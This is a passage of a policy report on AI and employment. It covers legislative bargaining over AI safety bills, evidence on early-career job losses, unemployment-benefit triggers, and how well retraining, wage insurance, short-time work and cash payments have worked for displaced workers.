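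A bargain with the president is also possible. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, along with a clause that would override state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The December bills drop the override, which is what the White House wants most, so their sponsors have stronger protections to offer voters but less to offer Trump. Another route would be to write the Accord's outside audits into law. Trump would find that harder to reject, because the document he signed acknowledges that doing so may make sense later.

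Democrats can investigate without his signature. From January, their committees can subpoena the administration's unpublished testing framework, developers' incident records and the results of tests on unreleased models. A committee with a Democratic majority needs no Republican votes to issue a subpoena, though the White House and the companies might fight it in court. The material would help legislators decide what counts as an incident and which tests to require.

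## How to detect job losses early and respond automatically

The American labour market as a whole shows little sign of damage from AI so far. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and saw no significant effect yet. The worrying evidence is about people at the start of their careers, who are too few to change the national figures much.

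### What the newest studies found

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records for millions of workers from ADP, an American payroll company. It compares occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. By June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

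According to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień* (2026), young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19 percent gap. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young people's jobs in the more exposed ones disappeared.

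Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators rather than proof of cause. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI.

One such survey is the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used it to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of the four previous summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who cannot find programming work and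 takes a job in a bar reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

Studies from Germany, France and Canada also disagree. The German figures come from the ifo Institute, as reported in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The French figures come from Bertheau's *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026), and the Canadian figures from Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

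| Country | Measure, from 2022 to 2026 | Occupations most at risk from AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Full-time employment, ages 20 to 24 | Down 14% | Up 1.8% for workers of all ages in the same occupations |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% in the least exposed occupations |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15 to 29 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% in occupations with low exposure |

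In France, hiring of young people fell much more where AI could do the work, while in Canada it fell more where AI could not. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that French employers also ended fewer contracts and that total staff did not differ clearly between companies that used AI heavily and others. Eurofound, an EU agency, examined all 27 member states up to 2025 and found no disproportionate harm to the young. It classified occupations by how much workers use AI, whereas ifo classified them by what AI could do.

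In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August, only about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement (SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026)). The job-loss figure leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, because workers cannot report losing them.

### The forecasts

Amodei made his best-known forecast in a 2025 interview with VandeHei and Allen. The New Republic's *Protecting Workers From AI Is Easier Said Than Done* reports an even gloomier forecast from the head of the telephone company Verizon. Hindustan Times' *Can America retrain workers before AI leaves them behind?* includes an estimate from Goldman Sachs. The *Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026.

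| Who | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years from 2025 |
| Dan Schulman, Verizon | Unemployment of 20–30% | Two to five years |
| Goldman Sachs | About 10 million American jobs displaced | Ten years |
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT | AI can do 10% of jobs | Ten years |
| 16 economists | Eight expect no net change in jobs, five net losses, three net growth | Not given |

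These forecasts predict different things. Acemoglu gave Guggenheim a prediction of what AI will be able to do, and Guggenheim's newsletter presented it as a forecast of displacement. An employer may keep a worker whose job AI could do, or move that worker to other tasks. Even so, Acemoglu has become less sceptical. According to Saunders in *AIPolitics 15*, he earlier expected AI to meaningfully affect only about 5 percent of the economy.

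Goldman Sachs' figure is also compatible with no net change in jobs. Ten million over ten years is a million a year, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, most of whom find other work. Unemployment would rise only if AI displaced people faster than they could find new jobs.

Amodei's forecast extends to 2030, but its earliest date has passed with unemployment near 4 percent. Sam Altman has admitted he expected more displacement by now. Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises governments to choose measures that make sense under any of the competing forecasts, starting with better data and trials of wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

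### Why AI's share is hard to isolate

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as interest rates were rising and companies were scaling back hiring after the pandemic. A study's result therefore depends heavily on its starting year. In Canada, for example, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 percent in 2022 to 1.9 percent in 2026. It had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so most of the fall came before ChatGPT could have caused it.

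Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations avoids some of this problem, but it can overstate job losses when workers move from one group to the other. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and AI pushes five from the exposed group into the unexposed one. The exposed group, with 95 workers, is now 9.5 percent smaller than the unexposed group, with 105, although only 5 percent of the exposed workers moved and nobody is unemployed.

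Employers' explanations are unreliable too. The Straits Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) reports that more than 115,000 American jobs had been lost to AI by June. Rogers (2026), writing a few weeks later in *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, gives a lower total and blames the slump on hype rather than AI. Companies with falling sales may tell investors that they are automating, and companies that are automating may prefer not to tell their staff.

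### What better measurement needs

No single source of data can show whether AI is causing job losses. Payroll records show whom companies hire but not why. AI companies can see which tasks people give their models, but not whether a customer then cancelled a vacancy. Employers know why they cut jobs, but have reasons not to be fully honest about it. A statistical agency could learn much more by combining all three sources.

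| Data | What companies share freely | What would probably take a law |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | ADP gives Stanford researchers access, and they publish regular indicators | Timely records from all employers, including each worker's occupation |
| Use of AI | Anthropic's Economic Index, and OpenAI's analysis of how people and businesses use its models | Comparable figures from every large developer, including unflattering ones |
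| Reasons for job cuts | Whatever a company chooses to announce | Reports to the government, with a penalty for false ones |

Employers already have to report wages to state unemployment offices every quarter, but most states do not ask for workers' occupations. States could add that question without regulating any AI developer.

Companies publish useful usage data, but each company decides what to count and when to stop. OpenAI's analysis, summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, found that senior staff and heavy users mostly work with its coding agent. This finding helps track adoption but doesn't show whom their employers stopped hiring. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) concedes that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story" and asks for reporting requirements on AI developers and other firms, including itself. It also wants a small government unit to track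 AI's effects in each sector and flag early signs of trouble.

A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the data (CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). To catch the change that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, employers would also have to report the positions they left unfilled because of AI. Another bipartisan bill, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would add questions about AI to federal job surveys. Agencies could add many of those questions without a new law if they had the money, but a law would make it harder for a later administration to drop them.

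Claims for unemployment benefits are the fastest official signal because they arrive weekly, but they miss most unemployed people. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. New graduates who have never worked generally cannot claim them.

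### How triggers work

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a prepared response. Its main advantage is speed. When COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, new benefit claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. Congress then had to create three emergency programmes to cover people the normal system excluded, provide extra weeks of benefits and raise payments (NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026)).

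The United States already has a trigger, created by Congress in 1970, that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic's framework, it can activate late and unevenly. One reason is that the basic version counts people drawing benefits, so it misses unemployed people who never applied. States may add a version based on the ordinary unemployment rate, but some have not.

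Jim VandeHei proposes a national unemployment rate of 6 percent as the trigger. The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed to start payments to households early in a recession, uses the change in unemployment instead. It triggers when the three-month average of the national rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months.

Suppose unemployment has been 4.2 percent for more than a year and then begins to climb.

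| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise above the previous year's low | What fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.23% | 0.03 | |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.30% | 0.10 | |
| 3 | 4.6% | 4.43% | 0.23 | |
| 4 | 4.8% | 4.60% | 0.40 | |
| 5 | 5.0% | 4.80% | 0.60 | Sahm rule |
| 6 | 5.2% | 5.00% | 0.80 | |
| 7 | 5.4% | 5.20% | 1.00 | |
| 8 | 5.6% | 5.40% | 1.20 | |
| 9 | 5.8% | 5.60% | 1.40 | |
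| 10 | 6.0% | 5.80% | 1.60 | 6 percent trigger |

The Sahm rule triggers five months earlier. In those five months, another 1.7 million people become unemployed, in a labour force of about 170 million.

The 6 percent trigger works better than the Sahm rule when unemployment rises slowly. If unemployment rose by a tenth of a point every three months, the three-month average would never be more than 0.4 points above its low of the previous year. The Sahm rule would never fire, but the 6 percent trigger would fire after four and a half years. The Sahm rule also switches off too soon if unemployment stays high. If unemployment stayed at 6 percent from month 10, the rule's reading would fall below half a point in month 21, because the previous year's low would have risen too. The rule can also give a false alarm, as it did in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed.

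Both triggers can miss losses among young office workers. Suppose there are 2.5 million of them and a fifth lose their jobs to AI. Even if all 500,000 become unemployed, the national rate rises by only 0.3 points, to 4.5 percent. It would take about 850,000 more unemployed people within a year to trigger the Sahm rule. Even if all 2.5 million became unemployed, the rate would reach only about 5.7 percent, below the 6 percent trigger. In practice, many would take worse jobs, return to college or stop looking, so the rate would rise even less.

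Other proposals have higher thresholds. Senator Ron Wyden's bill of October 2026 would extend benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Anthropic links its proposals to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks. If the rate in the example kept rising by 0.2 points a month, Wyden's trigger would fire in month 23 and Anthropic's second level would begin in month 30. Anthropic does not specify which historical peak defines the third level. The official monthly rate reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, but estimates for the Great Depression are around 25 percent.

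Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It also wants officials to watch wages, underemployment, the share of people working or looking for work, and labour's share of national income, but sets no thresholds for them. Third Way, a centrist think tank, would expand benefits automatically when layoffs spike. That might be faster, but it would miss hiring freezes.

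None of these triggers requires proof that AI caused the unemployment. That is a great advantage for a general benefit, since a laid-off clerk needs money whatever the cause. A programme only for workers who lost their jobs to AI would have to determine whether AI caused each applicant's job loss, as the federal programme for workers displaced by trade once had to do for trade.

### The labour agendas, and who would pay

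Company leaders, a philanthropist and several legislators have published plans for workers.

| Plan | Main proposals | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, June 2026 | Better data, wage insurance, training and tax credits for keeping staff now, longer unemployment benefits at about 10% unemployment, and perhaps a basic income beyond that | The government at first, later perhaps taxes on AI use, consumption or capital gains |
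| OpenAI, April 2026 | Public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and tax changes | Not settled |
| Bill Gates, December 2026 | Taxes that favour human workers, some jobs reserved for people, and preparation for mass job losses | Partly employers that automate, through the tax changes |
| Senator Mark Kelly, September 2026 | A fund that could retrain displaced workers | AI companies, through a usage tax, a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50% tax on excess profits |

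Anthropic's plan is the most detailed. It would give more Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. The accounts would need years to grow, so Anthropic wants to open them before unemployment rises. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to slow how quickly companies replace workers. It thinks these would have to cover every company in a field, because companies that held back alone would lose ground to competitors. Supporters of binding rules make the same argument about AI developers.

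The company is less definite about funding. Its framework only lists possible taxes for the worst case, and Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", although *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan to pay for the jobs that AI destroys. Amodei mentions taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic pledged $350 million for research and a fellowship programme. Divided among a million displaced workers, that would be $350 each, less than an average week's unemployment benefit.

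OpenAI's paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, drew similar complaints. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes the former Senate adviser Soribel Feliz, who thought the ideas were sound but saw a gap between naming solutions and building "real mechanisms to achieve them". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment suspected that the paper was cover for avoiding regulation, and wanted the industry to spend its lobbying money promoting the agenda.

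According to Fried, Gates gives teaching as an example of work to reserve for people. He points to the government's responses to the Great Depression and COVID-19 as examples of the scale of help to prepare for.

Representative Greg Casar's tax proposal addresses a real imbalance. He argues that the current system rewards automation because it taxes wages but not AI. An employer pays 7.65 percent in payroll taxes on most wages, so replacing a worker who earns $60,000 saves $4,590 on top of the salary. Casar's bill would tax AI companies by the number of tokens their models process and use the money to create jobs. The tax would act as a kind of trigger because its rate would rise with unemployment. But the rate would also rise in a recession that AI had not caused, and the tax would apply to a hospital's use of AI as well as to a company's use of AI to replace its call centre.

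In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht says he would rather pay for the transition through corporate income tax. This would collect more from companies that profit from AI and little from those still losing money on it. It would also have less effect on whether an employer chooses a worker or a machine.

### Why benefits and taxes need legislation

Congress could adopt much of this without testing any AI models or imposing safety duties on their developers, but it would still have to legislate. Only Congress can impose a federal tax or authorise federal spending, and states set most unemployment benefits in their own statutes. A president cannot promise 52 weeks of payments by executive order, and a company's pledge to share its profits does not give laid-off workers a legal right to payment.

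A trigger also needs a law to make it automatic. Without one, unemployment reaching 6 percent would only start a debate in Congress. Even with a law, an office must be able to carry it out. During the pandemic, many states took months to add emergency extensions to their old computer systems. If payments started six months after the Sahm rule was triggered in month 5, they would arrive in month 11, after unemployment had passed 6 percent. States can begin replacing those systems now, whatever Congress decides about triggers.

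The bills have made little progress. Most Republicans have followed President Trump's hands-off approach, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, and even Warner and Hawley's bipartisan reporting bill has stalled. From January, Democrats could pass a benefit trigger and a tax to pay for it without Republican votes, because Senate rules allow a simple majority to pass many tax and spending measures. The president could still veto the bill, and Democrats do not have this option for model testing.

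## Which forms of help for displaced workers have worked

Benefits replace lost pay for a while, but most preparation plans also promise to get displaced workers into new jobs. Governments have tried to do this since the 1960s, and researchers have tested several of the methods. A fair test needs a comparison group, because many people find work without help, and those who sign up for a course may be keener or more desperate than those who don't. A randomised trial assigns help by lottery, so a later difference in earnings is probably due to the programme.

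Nearly all these tests took place in labour markets where most displaced workers could eventually find another job. AI might permanently end demand for some kinds of work, displace workers in many occupations at once, or automate jobs while people are still training for them. A programme that helped people after a factory closed could fail under any of these conditions.

### General retraining

The largest American trial tested services at local job centres funded by the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Congress replaced the act in 2014, but its successor funds much the same services. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports results for more than 35,000 people who enrolled in 28 randomly chosen areas between 2011 and 2013. A lottery put them into three groups. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. Another could also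 get help from staff, including one-on-one advice and skills assessments. The third could get all of this and apply for funded training.

Access to funded training produced no detectable gain in employment or earnings over 30 months. But the trial was a weak test of training, because many people in the other groups found courses elsewhere. Half of those with access to funded training enrolled in a course, compared with 41 percent of those who had only staff help. Even if training raised pay by $5,000 a year for each extra person trained, that nine-point difference in enrollment would raise the group's average pay by only $450. The courses also had faults. About one trainee in five dropped out, and only 41 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found work in it.

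Help from staff did much better. It raised earnings by about $3,300 over three years according to employers' records, or by $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys. The lower figure is safer because the records cover everyone in the trial and do not depend on people's memories. Either gain is large for a service that gave people an average of only 27 more minutes of individual help. This group also earned more credentials than the group with basic services, so staff may have steered people towards better courses. Mathematica Policy Research estimates that society gained at least $3,000 per person after costs.

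Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, have produced conflicting results on training. An official evaluation published in 2012 matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants were still earning less four years later. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman used a better comparison. Some government investigators approved far more applications than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on which investigator handled the case. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage shrank to nothing by the end of the decade, so even successful retraining may need repeating.

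TAA was also expensive. It spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each, including extended unemployment benefits.

In a newer study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues find that training raised the earnings of workers in jobs that AI could do by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. Most of the gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI. An earlier version of the study (Lahey, Hyman and colleagues, 2025) found that workers who aimed at AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than those who took more general training, which is a reason not to assume that everyone should learn to work with AI.

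These results come from comparing trainees with similar people, not from a randomised trial. The gains were also largest when employers were short of staff, which is the opposite of what mass displacement would bring. The most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025), which are not the jobs that dominate the AI debate. A laid-off programmer would have to replace a much higher salary.

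*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It examines over 23 million records from the current federal programme, from 2017 to 2023, and finds that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and some of the apparent wage gains may have been ordinary recovery from an unusually bad year. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because very few people in this one received formal training, and it measures exposure by how routine a job is rather than by how exposed it is to AI. Its findings therefore apply more to the system as it operates than to what a good course could achieve.

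### Training for one industry

Some training programmes choose an industry that is short of workers, ask employers what skills they need, screen applicants, train them for a recognised certificate and help them find jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants in all. Most participants had low incomes and no college degree.

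| Evaluation | Trained for | Early gain in yearly earnings | Latest gain | Net cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programmes) | Computer repair, health care, construction, manufacturing | 29% in year 2 | No later follow-up | – |
| WorkAdvance (four programmes) | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental clean-up | 14% in year 2 | 12% in year 6 to 7 | $4,459 to $7,527 |
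| Project Quest | Health care | 21% in year 6 | 15% in year 11 | About $10,500, plus college costs |
| Year Up | IT and business operations, ages 18 to 24 | 39% in year 2 | 34% in year 5 | $23,135 |

Few training programmes have produced gains this large, and even fewer have sustained them for so long. Year Up, the most expensive, returned $1.66 in benefits for every dollar spent within five years. Participants gained mainly by getting better-paid jobs rather than working more often.

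The averages combine very different results from different providers. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2020) followed the 2,564 people in WorkAdvance until 2018. At Per Scholas, an experienced IT trainer in New York, participants earned an average of $38,404 that year, $6,281 more than applicants who had lost the lottery for a place. At the other three providers, the differences ranged from $787 to $2,849, and none was statistically significant. A government that paid hundreds of new organisations to copy Per Scholas should expect results closer to those of the other three.

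Screening also limits how widely the results apply. Applicants had to show motivation and, depending on the provider, pass reading and mathematics tests or a drug test before they entered the lottery. The trials therefore measured the programmes' effects on people who passed the screening, and offer little evidence of how they would affect everyone who lost a job.

Trainees may also have taken jobs that other people would have got. A French experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this by varying how many young jobseekers in each area received help with their search. Where unemployment was high, some of the jobs found by those who got help would otherwise have gone to those who did not. Katz and colleagues think this happens less with industry-based programmes because they aim at employers who are short of staff. After widespread AI displacement there might be fewer such employers,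 which would weaken this argument.

The choice of industry is the bigger problem. The two programmes with the best results, Year Up and Per Scholas, prepare people for entry-level IT and office work, where the evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of young people is strongest. Trials that ended before 2020 are not evidence that those jobs will still exist. Health care may be a safer choice, but Project Quest's gains took three years to appear, and anyone planning a course that long has to guess what AI will be able to do by the end of it.

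Per Scholas offers one reason for optimism. It taught computer repair in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills by the 2010s. The earlier program raised earnings by 35 percent and the later one by 26 percent. Trainers who work closely with employers can learn when to update their courses, as long as the skills employers need change slowly enough for the trainers to keep up.

Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US, a nonprofit created in response to AI, has more than $500 million for training pilots, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. RAISE US has no results yet. At WorkAdvance's cost per person, $500 million would train roughly 66,000 to 112,000 people.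 The pilots would be useful for finding out what works, but Goldman Sachs' forecast implies about a million displaced workers a year, far more than they could train.

### Wage insurance

TAA offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a new job that paid less than their old one and no more than $50,000. It covered half the gap between the old and new wage for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000.

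A worker who loses a $50,000 job and accepts one at $40,000 earns $10,000 a year less. The programme pays half of that, $5,000 a year, so the worker's income before tax is $45,000 until the payments stop. Other cases work out as follows if the worker finds the new job quickly.

| Old salary | New salary | Half the gap, per year | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $44,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
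| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000, because of the limit |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | Nothing, because the new salary is too high |

The rules rewarded workers for finding a job quickly. The two years began when the worker found a job or when unemployment benefits ran out (normally after 26 weeks), whichever came first. Someone who took a year to find the $40,000 job would have about 18 months left and collect $7,500.

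Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit as a natural experiment. Workers who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 are otherwise very similar, so a jump in employment at that age probably comes from the insurance. Other rules also change at 50, notably those for disability benefits, so the study subtracted the change in employment at 50 among workers whose TAA applications the government had refused. It covers 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

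Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Not counting the insurance payments, they earned over $18,000 more in four years than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 in total. They gained mainly by returning to work about three months sooner. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work longer, so an early return also protected their wages. The insurance did not push them into worse jobs, but it also did not move more of them into growing industries, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

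The programme also paid for itself: it cost the government roughly $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and returned about $10,800 through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. Earlier schemes in Canada and Germany, which had stricter conditions, had modest or unclear effects. Canada's required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germany's required them to apply before starting the new job.

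*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found in data from Virginia that wage insurance and TAA's training may have had similar long-run effects. If so, wage insurance is the better choice for older workers, because it costs less and does not require guessing which skills will be in demand.

That is also its main advantage as a response to AI. The insurance worked equally well for workers with different levels of education, and in areas of high and low unemployment. But it only helps if there are lower-paid jobs for people to take, and two years of payments only postpone the loss if AI has permanently reduced what a worker can earn. A national scheme might also work differently. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people claiming unemployment benefits qualified for TAA's version, and employers did not know who they were. If almost every applicant had wage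 insurance, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference.

Coverage would need to change as well. A $50,000 ceiling excludes many of the office workers whom AI may displace. Wage insurance also cannot help graduates who cannot find a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. TAA stopped accepting new workers in 2022, so Congress would have to create a replacement.

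### Short-time work

Under short-time work, an employer cuts hours instead of staff, which keeps people who know the job, and the government replaces part of their lost pay. Germany's scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, normally replaces 60 percent of lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. A childless worker who takes home €3,000 a month and goes down to half-time loses €1,500 and receives €900 in support, for a total of €2,400.

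Germany made short-time work famous in 2009. Its economy shrank by more than 5 percent and about 1.5 million people were on short time at the peak, but unemployment hardly rose. Short-time work explains only part of this. *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?* (2011), by Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt, gives more weight to employers' caution in hiring before the crisis and to accounts in which workers had saved up overtime. A 2011 OECD study by Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn credits the scheme with saving more than 200,000 permanent jobs in Germany. The scheme did not help temporary staff, who are often young.

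Almut Balleer and colleagues found in *Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (2016) that the standing rules of Germany's short-time work scheme stabilised employment, while the extra generosity politicians added during recessions did not. Employers could count on the standing rules before the crisis began, which is an argument for setting the response in advance.

Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (2023), in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions*, studied Italy's subsidy for keeping workers on reduced hours by comparing firms just large enough to qualify with slightly smaller ones. The subsidy cut hours sharply and saved many jobs while it lasted. But low-productivity firms were the most likely to use it, and when the slump persisted, the subsidy kept workers in those firms and made it harder for stronger firms to grow.

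Supporting the German worker above costs the state €900 a month. In a year-long recession, the state spends €10,800 and preserves a job that the worker and the employer both want to continue. If AI has permanently taken over half of that job, the state spends €21,600 over two years, and the worker still loses the job and is no better prepared for another.

Short-time work might still help in a narrower case, such as an accounting firm that can do its present work in fewer hours with AI and expects lower prices to bring in more clients within a year. A subsidy could help pay the staff until then, or fund training while they wait. It would need a firm end date, because neither the employer nor the government can be sure that the clients will come. Amodei defends incentives to retain staff for a different reason. He accepts that they are inefficient, but thinks the productivity gains from AI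 could cover the cost, and that slower job losses would give society time to adjust. His argument supports delaying job losses, so governments should budget for a delay rather than expect the jobs to survive.

### Cash without conditions

The best evidence on regular cash payments comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman supported. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. A lottery decided who got the larger sum.

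Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and that their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so they were still nearly $10,000 a year better off. Recipients did not find better jobs. Thubron, in *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*, reports that recipients spent more on basics such as food and housing, but that their physical health and long-term finances did not improve significantly.

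The cash payments did not get people into better work, but they did raise incomes, and participants worked only slightly less. That result should transfer to AI displacement better than most findings, because a payment buys groceries whether or not anyone is hiring, and working less does little damage when jobs are scarce. But the participants already had low incomes, and most had not just lost a career. A thousand dollars a month would not cover the rent of many former office workers.

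The first cash schemes created in response to AI are too small to provide much evidence. According to Thubron, one, the AI Dividend, pays $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who followed some recipients said the money made a great difference through small purchases that don't show up in economic data. Such accounts cannot show how the recipients would have fared without the money.

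### If demand for labour falls for good

All the programmes except cash depend on displaced workers finding other jobs. If AI could do most work more cheaply than people, retraining would move workers from one shrinking occupation to another, and wage insurance would not help workers who had no new job.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then raises output to 150, but workers' share falls to 30 percent, so workers get 45 and owners get 105. Workers' income has fallen by a quarter even though total output has grown by half. A tax that transferred 15 of the owners' extra 65 units to workers would restore workers' income to its old level.

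A universal basic income would use such taxes to share the gains through a regular payment to everyone. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of current federal spending. Paying the same to a million displaced workers would cost $12 billion a year. The United States could easily afford the smaller programme today, but the larger one becomes plausible only if AI produces the growth its developers expect and governments manage to tax it.

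Capital accounts would give people a share in the ownership of companies, so that they receive dividends as well as wages. Congress created a small version in 2025, the Trump Accounts, which start with $1,000 from the Treasury for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. In a Fox News opinion piece, the head of the Bipartisan Policy Center suggests that families use Trump Accounts to pay for education, and proposes separate tax-free accounts for workers to save for training.

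Such sums would not replace a wage. If $1,000 grew by 5 percent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 after 18 years. At a payout of 4 percent a year, that would provide perhaps $100 a year, while an income of $12,000 would require $300,000, so even accounts opened early would have to be large. Their attraction is political, because a legislature can cut a benefit in one budget but would find it harder to confiscate shares that people already own. But people in difficulty may sell their shares early, and everyone would be exposed to a fall in the stock market.

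Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. The share would be worth a lot only while computing power stayed scarce.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a public fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce employment, although part-time work increased. This is the best evidence on a payment that is both universal and permanent. But the dividend supplements wages, and nobody has tested one large enough to replace them.

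### How the programmes rank

The table ranks the programmes twice, from 1 (best) to 6. The first ranking is by the strength of the evidence that a programme achieves its own aim. The second is a judgement of how much of that result would probably remain if AI permanently displaced people from many occupations.

| Programme | Evidence | Transfer to AI | Main reason for the transfer ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
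| Industry-based training | 1 | 3 | It needs industries that still want workers, and AI may reach some of them |
| Unconditional cash | 2 | 1 | It does not depend on finding a job |
| Staff help with job search | 3 | 4 | When jobs are scarce, one person's gain may be another's loss |
| Wage insurance | 4 | 2 | It requires no forecast of skills, but lower-paid jobs must exist |
| Short-time work | 5 | 6 | It preserves jobs that are not coming back |
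| General retraining | 6 | 5 | Its effect is uncertain even in normal times, and past gains faded |

If AI displaces workers in only some occupations and employers are still hiring in others, industry-based training moves to the top of the second ranking, and staff help also moves up. Both can expand without new duties on AI companies, and states and charities can pay for them without waiting for Congress.

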